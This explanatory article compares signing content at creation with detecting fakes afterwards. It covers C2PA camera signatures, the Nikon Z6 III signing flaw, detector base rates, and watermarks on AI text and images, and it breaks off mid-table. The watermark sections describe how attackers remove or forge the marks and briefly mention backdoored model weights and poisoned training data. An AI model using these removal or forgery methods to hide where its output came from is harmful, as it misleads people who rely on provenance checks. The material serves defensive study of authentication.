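# Building trust in at creation versus detecting problems afterward in AI safety

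## What is the difference between building trust in and checking afterwards?

Someone who receives a digital file can decide whether to trust it by relying on evidence that its maker added when creating it, such as a digital signature. They can also examine the finished file for faults, whether or not the maker added such evidence. The same choice applies to photographs and videos, AI training data, AI models, and the models' behavior.

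A news photograph is the simplest case. In March and April 2023, the photojournalist Violeta Santos Moura photographed the front line in eastern Ukraine with a prototype Canon camera that signed each picture at the moment of capture. Simon's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* recounts that the news agency Reuters, Canon and the Starling Lab, a research group on data integrity, built the system together so that anyone could later check where a picture came from. Canon (2026) has since announced a commercial version for two of its cameras. This version follows C2PA, an open standard for recording the origin and edits of media.

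Most pictures reach an editor with no such signature. The editor can then upload the picture to a classifier, a program trained to tell AI-generated images from real ones. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, written for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) ran 15 authentic photographs related to the US-Iran war through five commercial tools. Ten of the 75 verdicts wrongly labelled the photograph as AI-generated. Six of those came from one tool, ScamAI, while Hive and Sightengine made no such errors. The sample is small, so the rates for individual tools are rough.

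Signing the picture in the camera is an example of *creation-time assurance*, which means putting evidence or properties into an artefact while making it so that others can rely on them later. Running the classifier is an example of *after-the-fact detection*, which means examining a finished artefact for faults or signs of its origin without relying on a record from its maker. Both approaches are also used outside photography.

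| Object | Put in at creation | Examined afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Photo, video or audio | A signature from the camera or editing software; a watermark (a hidden signal that a matching decoder can read later) | A detector (a classifier that judges from the content alone whether it is synthetic) |
| Model weights (the numbers that training sets, stored as a file) | A signature on the file; a signed statement of how the developer trained the model | A search for a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present) |
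| Training data | Data lineage (the record of which data went into a model, where they came from and what processing they went through) | A scan for poisoned examples, planted to change what the model learns |
| Model behaviour | A choice of training data that leaves out dangerous knowledge | A behavioural audit (a systematic search of the trained model for unwanted tendencies) |

The two approaches differ in what the person checking relies on. An editor who verifies a photograph's signature relies on something the maker did earlier, while an editor who uses a detector has only the picture and the quality of the detector to go on. Both checks happen after the picture is taken, so timing doesn't separate the two approaches. Watermarks are close to the boundary, because the maker has to insert the signal and someone else then has to find it in content that may have been through a lot of handling.

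"Creation-time assurance" also covers several different activities. A maker can record *who* made something, with a digital signature, or *how* it was made. A signed statement that one exact artefact was made in a certain way is called an *attestation*. In the Reuters project, Starling's software kept this sort of record. Whenever an editor changed a caption or cropped a picture, the software added an entry to the picture's manifest, the signed record of origin and edits attached to the file. For an AI model, an attestation might link one particular weights file to one particular training run on a listed set of data.

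Finally, a maker can shape *what the thing is*, for example by choosing training data that contain nothing about making pathogens. Shaping changes the model itself, whereas a signature doesn't make a model or photograph any better or worse. But a developer who filtered the data carefully and one who only claims to have done so can publish files that look much the same, so an outsider has no reason to rely on the filtering until somebody attests to it or tests the result.

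### How a digital signature works

Signing normally starts with a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, the *hash*. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for signatures, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs that produce the same hash. The hash serves as a fingerprint of the file. Poynter, a journalism institute, explains that if someone erases a shadow from a photograph, swaps a licence plate or brightens a face, the hash no longer matches that of the original. No one can rebuild the photograph from its hash.

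A hash by itself shows only that two files are identical. Anyone can compute one, so a forger could alter a photograph and circulate it with a new hash. Signatures address this with a *key pair*, which is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone. Only the private key can produce a signature, and the public key is enough to check it.

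In the Ukraine project, Canon wrote a different private key into the internal software of each prototype camera at the factory. When the photographer pressed the shutter, the camera computed a hash from the raw pixels and the metadata, such as the date, time and location. It signed the hash with its private key and attached the signature to the end of the image file before saving the picture to its memory card. When the picture arrived at the newsroom's server, Starling's software fetched a copy and checked the signature against the public keys it held for the cameras. Such a check recomputes the hash from the received file and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash, so it fails if even one pixel has changed.

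A public key is a number that doesn't show who owns it. NIST points out that a stranger with a working key pair could sign any text and pass it off as the US president's. The usual remedy is a *certificate*, a small file that binds a public key to a named owner. A certification authority, an organisation that both sides trust, checks the owner's identity and then signs the certificate with its own key. Starling didn't need certificates in the pilot because it already knew which cameras were in use. Canon's commercial system issues them because readers elsewhere in the world don't have that information.

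A valid signature thus depends on the authority having done its job and on the owner having kept the private key secret, since a thief who copies the key can sign anything and pass the check. It also depends on the mathematics. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer, and its *Digital Signatures* page describes two replacements that the US government had approved by August 2024. A more immediate worry arose on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the new post-quantum standards are unaffected. But they named no algorithm, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures now used on photographs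 and model files. The people who run such systems have good reason to switch to the new standards early, because a court or historian may need to verify a news picture decades from now.

### A record of history and an estimate of a property

If the signature on a photograph is valid, the key is safe and the mathematics holds, the editor knows that a particular camera produced those pixels and that metadata, and that nobody has changed them since. The picture may still be misleading. Canon acknowledges that the system will flag a change to a single pixel but cannot flag a scene that someone staged before the shot. The recorded time of capture may also be wrong, because it comes from the camera's internal clock, which Canon does not guarantee to be accurate. Similarly, a signature on a weights file can show which company released a model, but not whether the model has serious faults.

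A detector instead estimates whether a picture is synthetic, and it needs no cooperation from whoever made the picture. This is an advantage because signed photojournalism makes up only a fraction of the images in circulation, and a forger is unlikely to volunteer an honest record. But the detector has no access to the picture's history, and innocent processing can mislead it. Blachez and colleagues describe a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, in a café, posted to counter rumours of his death. Hive's tool rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Social media users then cited the result as proof that Netanyahu was dead. A comparison with other pictures of the same café established that the video was real.

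Newsrooms have long relied on the reputation of their suppliers, a looser safeguard than either method. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, trace how this failed in early 2026. An Iranian photo agency called SalamPix supplied AI-generated and manipulated pictures to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them on to other agencies, and those agencies sent them to newsrooms including *Der Spiegel* and the German broadcaster DW. German law generally allows media outlets to trust what an established agency sends them. The largest Dutch agency eventually removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs from its database. Journalists who looked closely at the pictures found bulging walls, a gunman with two different feet, and gibberish in place of Farsi lettering.

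A signature from SalamPix would not have prevented this, since it would only have confirmed that the pictures came from SalamPix. A signature made inside a camera would have been much harder to supply for a picture that no camera took. But a missing camera signature would have alerted the agencies only if they expected one from every contributor, and in early 2026 few photographers could have provided one. Later examination caught the pictures that the chain of trust had let through, but only after they were published.

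### Why most of a detector's alarms can be false

Three numbers determine how far you can trust a detector's verdict. The *detection rate* is the share of synthetic pictures that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of authentic pictures that it wrongly flags. The *base rate* is the share of synthetic pictures among all those it examines, which depends on where the pictures come from, not on the detector.

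The first two often pull against each other, because a detector produces a score and somebody has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. In the NewsGuard test, Sightengine flagged none of the 15 real photographs, but it also caught only five of 15 versions that the testers had altered with AI to change their meaning. ScamAI caught 12 of the altered versions and wrongly flagged six real ones. Tools do differ in quality as well: AI or Not caught all 15 with one false alarm. (It also labelled 87% of lightly retouched photographs as AI-generated, which may or may not count as an error, depending on what the user wanted to know.)

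When synthetic images are rare, most of the images a detector flags can be real, and this base-rate effect is easy to overlook. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are synthetic, and a detector catches 95% of synthetic images but also flags 5% of real ones. It flags 95 of the 100 synthetic images and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct. An editor who treated each flag as proof of fakery would be wrong roughly five times out of six, even though the detector classifies 95% of all the images correctly.

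In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

*b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

If half of the images were synthetic, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If the base rate stays at 1%, the false positive rate has to fall to just under 1% before even half of the flags are correct. Only five of the 9,410 unflagged images are synthetic, so in this example the detector is much more reliable when it doesn't flag an image than when it does. Most of that reliability for unflagged images comes from the low base rate, since 99% of the images were real before anyone ran the detector.

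False alarms are a bigger problem at high volume. DW has received an average of 140,000 agency images a day since the start of 2026, according to Baig and Kietzmann. Nobody knows what share is synthetic, but at the rates from the example, a detector would raise about 1,330 correct alarms and 6,930 false ones every day. A newsroom would probably do better to run the detector on pictures it already has reason to doubt, where the base rate is higher, and to treat a flag as a prompt for further checking. The same arithmetic applies to scanning model files for backdoors or training data for poisoned examples, where faults may well be rarer than 1%.

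### Older roots

Both sides of this argument are older than generative AI. The management thinker W. Edwards Deming told manufacturers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and to build the quality in instead. Hunter, in *Inspection is too late*, summarises the reason as being that a product is already good or bad by the time it is inspected. Deming still thought inspection was useful for learning whether a process had gone wrong, and offered a formula for comparing the costs. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, adds that Deming made an exception for products such as integrated circuits, where nobody knew how to build the quality in, and that even the best carmakers still test every engine. In software, the programmer Ken Thompson showed how inspection can fail. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described altering a compiler, the program that turns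 human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run. Whenever the altered compiler processed the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let Thompson in. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source code, and every later compiler would still carry them. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", however carefully you read the source, and expected faults at lower levels, such as the code built into a processor, to be even harder to find. The example also shows a limit of records made at creation, because the altered compiler could have carried a valid signature and a true statement that the official tools had built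 it from clean source code.

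## What does a signature on a photo or video prove?

A valid signature on a photo or video proves that a particular signer made a particular statement about that exact file, but not that the statement is true or the scene was genuine. How far the statement can be trusted depends on what the signer could know about the photo or video and how hard it is to get the signing device to sign something else.

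The most widely adopted standard for such statements is C2PA, which Canon's commercial cameras follow. It is named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The group's public name for the manifests is Content Credentials.

### How a camera builds a manifest

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, sets out what happens when someone takes a photograph with a C2PA camera:

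1. The camera writes several *assertions*, which are individual statements about the picture. One may record the camera model and location, and another may hold a thumbnail. Two are compulsory for a new picture: a list of actions, such as "created", and a hash of the content.
2. The camera lists the assertions in a *claim*, with a hash of each one.
3. It signs the claim with a private key and adds the certificate that identifies the signer, which is usually a hardware maker, software maker or publisher and not the photographer.
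4. It embeds the whole manifest in the image file.

The signature directly covers only the claim, but the claim contains a hash of every assertion, and one of those assertions contains a hash of the picture. Changing a pixel or the recorded location later therefore causes a mismatch. Video files work the same way. Live video has no finished file to hash, so under version 2.3 a broadcaster can sign it segment by segment.

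Editing a picture changes its pixels, so it no longer matches the original hash. An editing program that supports C2PA therefore creates a new manifest with a new hash and lists the earlier version as an *ingredient*. It first validates the ingredient's manifest and records the result, and the old manifest normally stays in the file beside the new one. However, a validator can compare only the newest hash with the picture, because the file no longer contains the original pixels. The reader has to rely on the editing program for the link between the two versions. A thumbnail in the camera's manifest can help the reader check that link, because the camera signed it too. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend that checking tools display thumbnails of the earlier versions and show where in the picture the edits are.

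### What a validator checks

A validator is a program or website that reads the manifest and checks it. The specification defines three grades for a manifest. It is *well-formed* if its contents follow the rules. It is *valid* if, in addition, nobody has changed it since signing, the signature matches, and the certificate was in date and was not reported as revoked. It is *trusted* if the certificate also traces back to an authority on a trust list that the validator accepts.

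C2PA signatures use the same kind of certificate as web browsers, but C2PA keeps its own trust list. In a reply to critics, C2PA (2025) explains that this list was unofficial until the group opened a public conformance programme, which admits certificate authorities that meet its policy. A validator may also accept other lists, and users may add individual signers they know, so two validators can give different results for the same file.

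| Check | What makes it fail | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | A change to the picture after signing | A picture that was already false when the device signed it |
| Signature | A change to the manifest, or the wrong key | Misuse of the right key |
| Trust list | No accepted authority vouches for the signer | A careless or dishonest signer who has a proper certificate |
| Dates | A signature from outside the certificate's period of validity | A wrong time on the camera's own clock |
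| Revocation | The issuer has withdrawn the certificate | A problem that nobody has reported yet |

A manifest can pass all these checks and still contain a false statement. C2PA says Content Credentials do not indicate whether provenance data are "true". In one attack Young and colleagues describe, a forger takes a screen capture of an AI-generated image, signs it with a certificate stolen from someone's device, and adds an assertion that a camera captured it. The forgery passes the checks until the theft becomes known and the issuer revokes the certificate.

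A true statement can mislead as well. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can make a trivial change to it with an AI editing tool. The new manifest will accurately record the AI edit, but a website that shows only "edited with AI" will make the original event look invented. A camera can also accurately record that it captured an image when it was pointed at a computer screen. heise online's *Photo news* plays down this second risk on the grounds that the manifest also records who took the picture, when and where, and that some cameras store depth information from the autofocus. A supposed picture of the US president from an unknown person in a small German town would convince few people. That seems right for famous subjects, but it's less reassuring for a picture of an obscure street that could be anywhere.

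### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware, the camera's internal software, for its Z6 III. The update added C2PA signing through a service that Nikon aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way to make the camera sign a plainly false statement with a genuine key.

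PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how Horshack got a camera to sign a picture taken with another camera. Horshack owned two Z6 III cameras and had turned on C2PA signing in only one. Horshack photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with the non-signing camera, then moved the memory card to the signing one. That camera had a multiple-exposure mode, which merged two frames into one picture and let the user choose an existing file from the card as the first frame. Horshack chose the photo of the graphic, then took a black second frame by leaving the lens cap on. The camera signed the merged picture as its own photograph, and the online checking tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes C2PA, accepted it.

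Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that over the following weeks Horshack generated an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it into Nikon's raw file format and grafted it onto a file from the second camera. The signing camera accepted this file too. The result was an exact digital copy of the AI image with a genuine Nikon signature, without the quality loss that comes from photographing a screen.

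The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing pictures as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon therefore revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch. Honest early users lost their credentials too, and Nikon told them that the signatures on their pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance.

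Even then, some validators went on accepting the forgeries. The available tools could check whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, the forged images failed. Nikon had no control over other organisations' tools, but it switched off its own online verification, for all Nikon cameras according to heise online. Version 2.3 of the specification, published four months later, requires validators to attempt the revocation check. But it treats a skipped or unanswered check as information, not as a failure, so a validator that cannot reach the issuer may still report a revoked certificate as valid. Treating it as a failure would mean rejecting genuine pictures whenever the validator is offline.

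The camera accepted a file from elsewhere and signed the output as if it had come through its own lens. Horshack did not extract the key, forge a signature or find two pictures with the same hash, so the cryptography itself remained intact. PetaPixel suggests that the camera could refuse unsigned files in multiple exposures or not sign such pictures. C2PA also provides a way to disclose the imported frame by listing it as an ingredient. The practical damage was probably small, because few people relied on these signatures in 2025, but every later check depends on the step that failed. Heise online calls the camera the first link in the chain of trust and suggests that rival manufacturers test each other's new firmware for such gaps before release.

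### Why ordinary devices give weak evidence

Young and colleagues conclude more generally that a conventional offline device, such as a camera or voice recorder, cannot support high-confidence results. By "high confidence" they mean that a checker can verify claims about a file's origin and edits with certainty, under defined conditions.

Their argument starts from who controls the machine. When an AI company generates and signs an image in its own data centre, its administrators have good reason to keep the signing service trustworthy, and several layers of security protect both the key and the program that writes the manifest. On a personal computer, most operating systems let the owner replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Many devices have hardware that stops anyone from copying the key out, but far less prevents an unauthorised program from using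 the key where it is, so an attacker may not need to steal it. A validator can then establish that the file hasn't changed since signing, but not that the assertions were accurate when it was signed.

As a remedy, Young and colleagues propose using a *secure enclave*, a protected part of the hardware that runs code and holds data out of reach of the device's other software and, ideally, its owner. The enclave would store the key, assemble the manifest and sign it, all of which existing technology can do. Protecting the inputs is harder. If the path from the image sensor to the enclave is unprotected, an attacker can feed in any image and get back a valid signature, which is roughly what happened inside the Nikon. Phones are easier to secure because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed the built-in restrictions and can attest that the signing program is unmodified. PCs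 are the hardest, and securing them would mean rebuilding many applications.

Microsoft co-founded C2PA and sells cloud services, so it has some interest in ranking data centres above devices. The core of the argument still looks sound in light of the Nikon case. An awkward consequence is that the most secure manifests will tend to be those on AI-generated images, because a company can observe every step of making them, while the photographs people most want to verify come from devices that strangers control.

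C2PA responds by grading the signers. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two assurance levels for how confident one can be that a product signs only what it should. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate vendor SSL.com, describes level 1 as more flexible and level 2 as requiring more rigorous controls, often including special hardware for the keys. When the certificate authority issues a signing certificate, it checks both the product's design and the current state of the particular device, then writes the level into the certificate. A product designed for level 2 can therefore receive a level 1 certificate if the individual device falls short.

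With version 2.3, a camera that signs offline can carry a certificate that reflects how secure it is, and a checking site can distinguish a strong signature from a weak one. But Young and colleagues found no guidance yet on how sites should display the difference. If each platform decides for itself, some may hide manifests with weak signatures and others may give them the same badge as the rest. A well-protected key would not have prevented Nikon's fault, because the camera used its own key as designed. The security requirements do cover how content is handled before it is signed, so an assessor might have caught the fault if someone had thought to test the multiple-exposure mode.

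### Privacy, and witnesses without signing devices

A better record of where a picture came from can also endanger the person who took it. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that manifests can include precise locations and details about creators, which any compatible system can read automatically. In its own study of possible harms, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, C2PA accepts that state actors might misuse the system and that its tools "may result in human rights violations".

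C2PA answers that signing is optional, that creators should control what goes into the manifest, and that they can redact sensitive assertions such as location. A camera's certificate also doesn't have to name the photographer. These protections help, but they have gaps. A company that builds C2PA into its products may not give creators a choice, some assertions cannot be redacted, and redacted information may survive elsewhere. And if each camera has its own key, as Canon's prototypes for Reuters did, the same public key verifies the signatures on all of that camera's pictures. Anyone who can link one of those pictures to a photographer can then link the others.

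The opposite worry is that viewers may come to distrust honest footage from people who cannot sign it, such as someone who films an atrocity on an old phone. As more honest pictures are signed, an unsigned picture becomes more likely to be fake. Suppose that 1% of the pictures reaching an editor are fake and that no fake carries a valid signature. If no honest pictures are signed either, an unsigned picture has a 1% chance of being fake. If 90% of honest pictures are signed, the chance rises to about 9%, and if 99% are signed, it reaches about 50%.

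An editor would be wrong to apply that 50% to every unsigned picture. Where few people own signing devices, an honest picture probably has no signature, so a missing signature is weak evidence of fakery. Young and colleagues likewise want the industry to find ways to present unsigned material without discrediting it, and they expect investigators to keep using context and forensic evidence for such material. They also want signing available on many more devices, including in areas where the internet is intermittent or cut off. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras, phones and recorders to offer an option to include provenance data.

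Wider access would help, but it runs into the security problem above. A witness with a cheap phone in a blackout may get only a low-assurance signature, so their pictures would rank below those of a news agency with expensive cameras. Some platforms also strip the manifest from signed pictures, though a watermark can sometimes help recover it.

### Signatures that have to last

Under the specification, a manifest without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. A time-stamp is a signed statement from an independent authority that the signature existed at a certain moment. If the manifest has one, the validator checks whether the certificate was valid at that moment, not whether it is valid today. An offline camera cannot fetch a time-stamp when it takes a picture, but someone can add one later if the certificate hasn't expired. News agencies that want their archives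 to stay verifiable have to add time-stamps this way routinely.

Signature algorithms also become easier to break as methods and computers improve. RSA, one of the families that C2PA allows, is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into its two primes. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit number. That result does not break C2PA's signatures, because C2PA requires RSA keys of at least 2048 bits and the difficulty of factoring rises steeply with length. No public information shows whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in unnamed algorithms affect C2PA.

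Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification allows seven signature algorithms, all based on RSA or elliptic curves. None is among the new post-quantum standards. When an algorithm weakens, C2PA can move it to a deprecated list, which is currently empty. Devices must then stop signing with it, but validators must still accept existing signatures. C2PA can also remove an algorithm from both the allowed and deprecated lists, and validators must then reject every signature that uses it.

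Once somebody can forge signatures made with an algorithm, C2PA must choose between two problems. If it keeps the algorithm on the deprecated list, a forger can pass off a new picture as an old one. If it removes the algorithm, every genuine photograph signed with it fails validation. A time-stamp made before the break, with an algorithm that is still sound, can show that a signature is older than the forger's ability to fake it. But this works only if C2PA leaves the old algorithm on the deprecated list and validators require such a time-stamp. The specification states that a camera's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely", but for a photograph that a court may need in thirty years, somebody will have to add the right time-stamps before the algorithm fails.

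## Can a watermark survive removal, and what does it add to a signature?

A good watermark survives much of the ordinary handling that separates a file from its signed manifest, such as taking a screenshot, but a determined attacker can usually remove it. It adds to a signature mainly by letting people find the signed manifest again after the file has lost it.

A watermark belongs to both approaches, because the maker adds it at creation but reading it later requires a statistical test on the content. The test can miss a mark or find one that isn't there. Unlike a detector, the decoder checks for a signal the maker chose, so the maker can estimate in advance how often unmarked content would pass the test by chance.

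### A watermark hidden in word choices

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published a method simple enough to work through by hand. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. The watermark changes this as follows:

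1. The software computes a hash of the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The green share is called γ (gamma) and is often a half.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then picks as usual.

The bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green word when several words would do equally well. It hardly matters when only one word fits, because that word's score is already far ahead, so the model still writes "Obama" after "Barack". Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists later and count the green tokens without access to the model.

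A writer who knows nothing of the lists will use green tokens at about the rate γ. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *g* are green, the test computes

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5 and 130 tokens are green. Chance predicts 100, and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so *z* is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest reporting a watermark when *z* is above 4, which in this example requires at least 129 green tokens. In theory, unmarked text scores above 4 about three times in 100,000.

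In the paper's experiment, marked passages of 200 tokens averaged about 160 green tokens, and the test caught 98.4% of them. The passages it missed were mostly predictable text, such as human writing the model had memorised. At the 1% base rate used in the earlier detector example, more than 99% of this test's flags would be correct, compared with 16% of the detector's.

That figure depends on the theoretical false positive rate, which is somewhat optimistic. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the measured rate for this test was consistently higher. Kirchenbauer and colleagues identify repetition as one cause. A pair of words that happens to be green counts as green every time it appears, so repetitive human text can look watermarked. Counting each pair only once reduces this problem. A university that wanted to use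 such a test against students would still need to measure the test's errors on real student essays.

### The watermark in Claude

Claude, Anthropic's language model, uses a newer design based on Google's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" could come next. A random number would normally settle the choice, but the watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Someone with the key can later check whether a text's word choices fit it. When Google DeepMind tested the technique on some of the traffic to its Gemini model, it found no statistically significant difference in user ratings. Anthropic introduced the watermark for models released after 2 August 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act.

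The watermark depends on Claude having a free choice between words, so it is sparse in code and factual passages, and a short text may contain too few choices for a confident result. A positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that human writing may trigger the test even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic expects light proofreading to change too few words to register. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a novel that a person wrote in Polish and Claude translated could test positive.

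Outsiders without the key cannot easily confirm that the watermark is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published test on Claude Fable, a model that Anthropic says it watermarks, and found no sign of a watermark in ten initial set-ups. A redesigned test found a pattern that suggested a watermark and was missing from two Claude models then listed as unmarked. The result was inconclusive because Fable's refusals to answer had skewed the data and an unmarked open model could produce a pattern just as large. Outsiders have to rely on the company's claim until they can use the detection service that Anthropic promised in August.

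### Watermarks in images and sound

*SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's account of its image watermark, describes an encoder that adds the mark to a finished picture and a matching decoder that reads it. The encoder doesn't depend on how the picture was made, so companies can use it with any image generator.

Google doesn't publish the decoder, but Meta's Pixel Seal works in a broadly similar way. It hides 256 bits (ones and zeros) in the picture. On an unmarked picture, the decoder gets about half of them right by chance. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) counted a mark as present if at least 75% of the bits (192 of 256) were right. The formula for the text watermark gives a *z* of 8 at that threshold, provided the bits behave like independent coin tosses. The decoder recovered 99.9% of the bits on average from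 500 marked images. After JPEG compression, a 10% crop or a simulated screenshot, it still recovered at least 90% from every image, whereas any of these changes would break the hash in a C2PA manifest.

Google introduced SynthID in 2023 and has since extended it across images, video, audio and text. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. Google's earlier post *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* put the total at 20 billion items. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs as other adopters. People had used Google's checking tools 50 million times by May, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*.

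OpenAI now uses SynthID watermarks and C2PA manifests together on its images because, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), a manifest holds more information, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot or a change of format. The company added the watermark to audio in July. Its public tool can confirm that a file came from OpenAI, but OpenAI tells developers that a file with no detected signal may still have come from another company's model, or from one of its own if the signals were damaged or the model was too old to add them.

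### Why no watermark can be permanent

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated how much editing their watermark could survive. If a 1,000-token text uses only green tokens, and someone who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way possible, the *z* score would still be about 6.3. They estimate that erasing the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of its tokens.

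A patient attacker can get past any such margin, as Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved. They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the content. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks, even when the key is secret, if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge quality, which means telling whether a changed version answers the original request as well as the first version did.
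- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

The proof relies on the test having a low false positive rate. To avoid flagging a lot of human work, the test can flag only a small share of all the good answers to a request. Someone who moves at random from one good answer to another will therefore almost certainly end up at one without the mark. They don't need to have the key or even know which watermark the company used.

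The second assumption can fail when the content can't be varied, as with an equation that has a single correct solution, but then there is no room for a watermark either. A more practical limit is that the proof guarantees only that the content keeps its quality, not its meaning. A student who wants to hide the use of AI only needs another essay that would get the same grade. A forger who needs a convincing picture of one particular event has to preserve much more, which probably makes removing the watermark harder. However, Zhang and colleagues expect the first assumption to become easier to meet as AI models get better at judging content.

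They also tested an attack of this kind on text from a small language model. The average *z* score for the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, well below the usual threshold, and the scores for two other text watermarks fell to similar or lower levels. GPT-4, which they used as a judge, preferred the original texts only slightly.

The theorem does not rule out *weak* watermarks, which resist a specified set of changes such as copying and light editing. Zhang and colleagues think these can still help keep AI-generated text out of training data, trace exact copies, and make cheating or misinformation harder. Weak watermarks can also identify AI images that people share without trying to hide their origin.

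### What removal and forgery tests have found

Tests on images and audio agree with the theory. In Microsoft's report on media authentication, Young and colleagues cite 2025 work that removed watermarks from both almost completely with little loss of quality. *MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 generator. The watermark withstood one removal attempt but failed against stronger ones. This shows that removal is possible, but the sample is too small to estimate how often it would succeed.

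Attackers can also use watermarks to make false claims. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) tested 48 pairings of an attack with a watermark on two sets of images. It reports that attackers could remove or replace the original marks, so that someone could later plausibly claim another person's image as their own. Young and colleagues note that if a forger copies a mark from one picture to another, the decoder will read a valid identifier that belongs to the first picture.

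They also warn that attackers can study a public decoder, and recommend that a company add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening one. Google and OpenAI have both opened checking tools to the public. Keeping the decoder private would make the watermark harder to attack, but readers and journalists would then have to ask the company to check each picture.

### Why open-weight models escape

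A company that runs a model on its own servers can watermark every output before the user receives it. If the company publishes the weights instead, anyone can run the model with their own software, and adding the watermark is usually a separate step that they can leave out. Nemecek and colleagues, for example, switched off the watermark built into Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, so that it wouldn't interfere with the one they were testing.

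Some researchers have trained the mark into the model's weights, so that there is no separate step to skip, but Zhang and colleagues' attack removed a mark of this type too. Regulation may partly help. From January 2027, California will forbid hosting platforms from knowingly offering generative systems that don't add lasting disclosures to their output, though this won't affect copies people have already downloaded. Many commercial generators also lack good watermarks, and a survey cited by Nemecek and colleagues found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators. The absence of a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a picture is real, because a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

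### Linking the watermark to a signed manifest

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker can conclude when a company combines a signed manifest, a watermark and a *fingerprint*. A media fingerprint, or soft hash, is a short code computed from the general appearance of a picture or sound of a recording. The company keeps it in a database and adds nothing to the file. Unlike the hash in a manifest, it usually stays the same after resizing or compression. Platforms use fingerprints to recognise known illegal images. But two different pictures can share a fingerprint, and attackers can create such matches on purpose, so a person should compare the pictures before relying on a match.

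In their scenario, the company generates and signs the content in a secure data centre. It stores a copy of the manifest, linked to both the watermark's identifier and the fingerprint. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might see after edits, attacks or database failures. Only 20 give high confidence. In 16, the manifest is still in the file and its hash matches. In the other four, the file's own manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches.

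| What the checker finds | Confidence |
|---|---|
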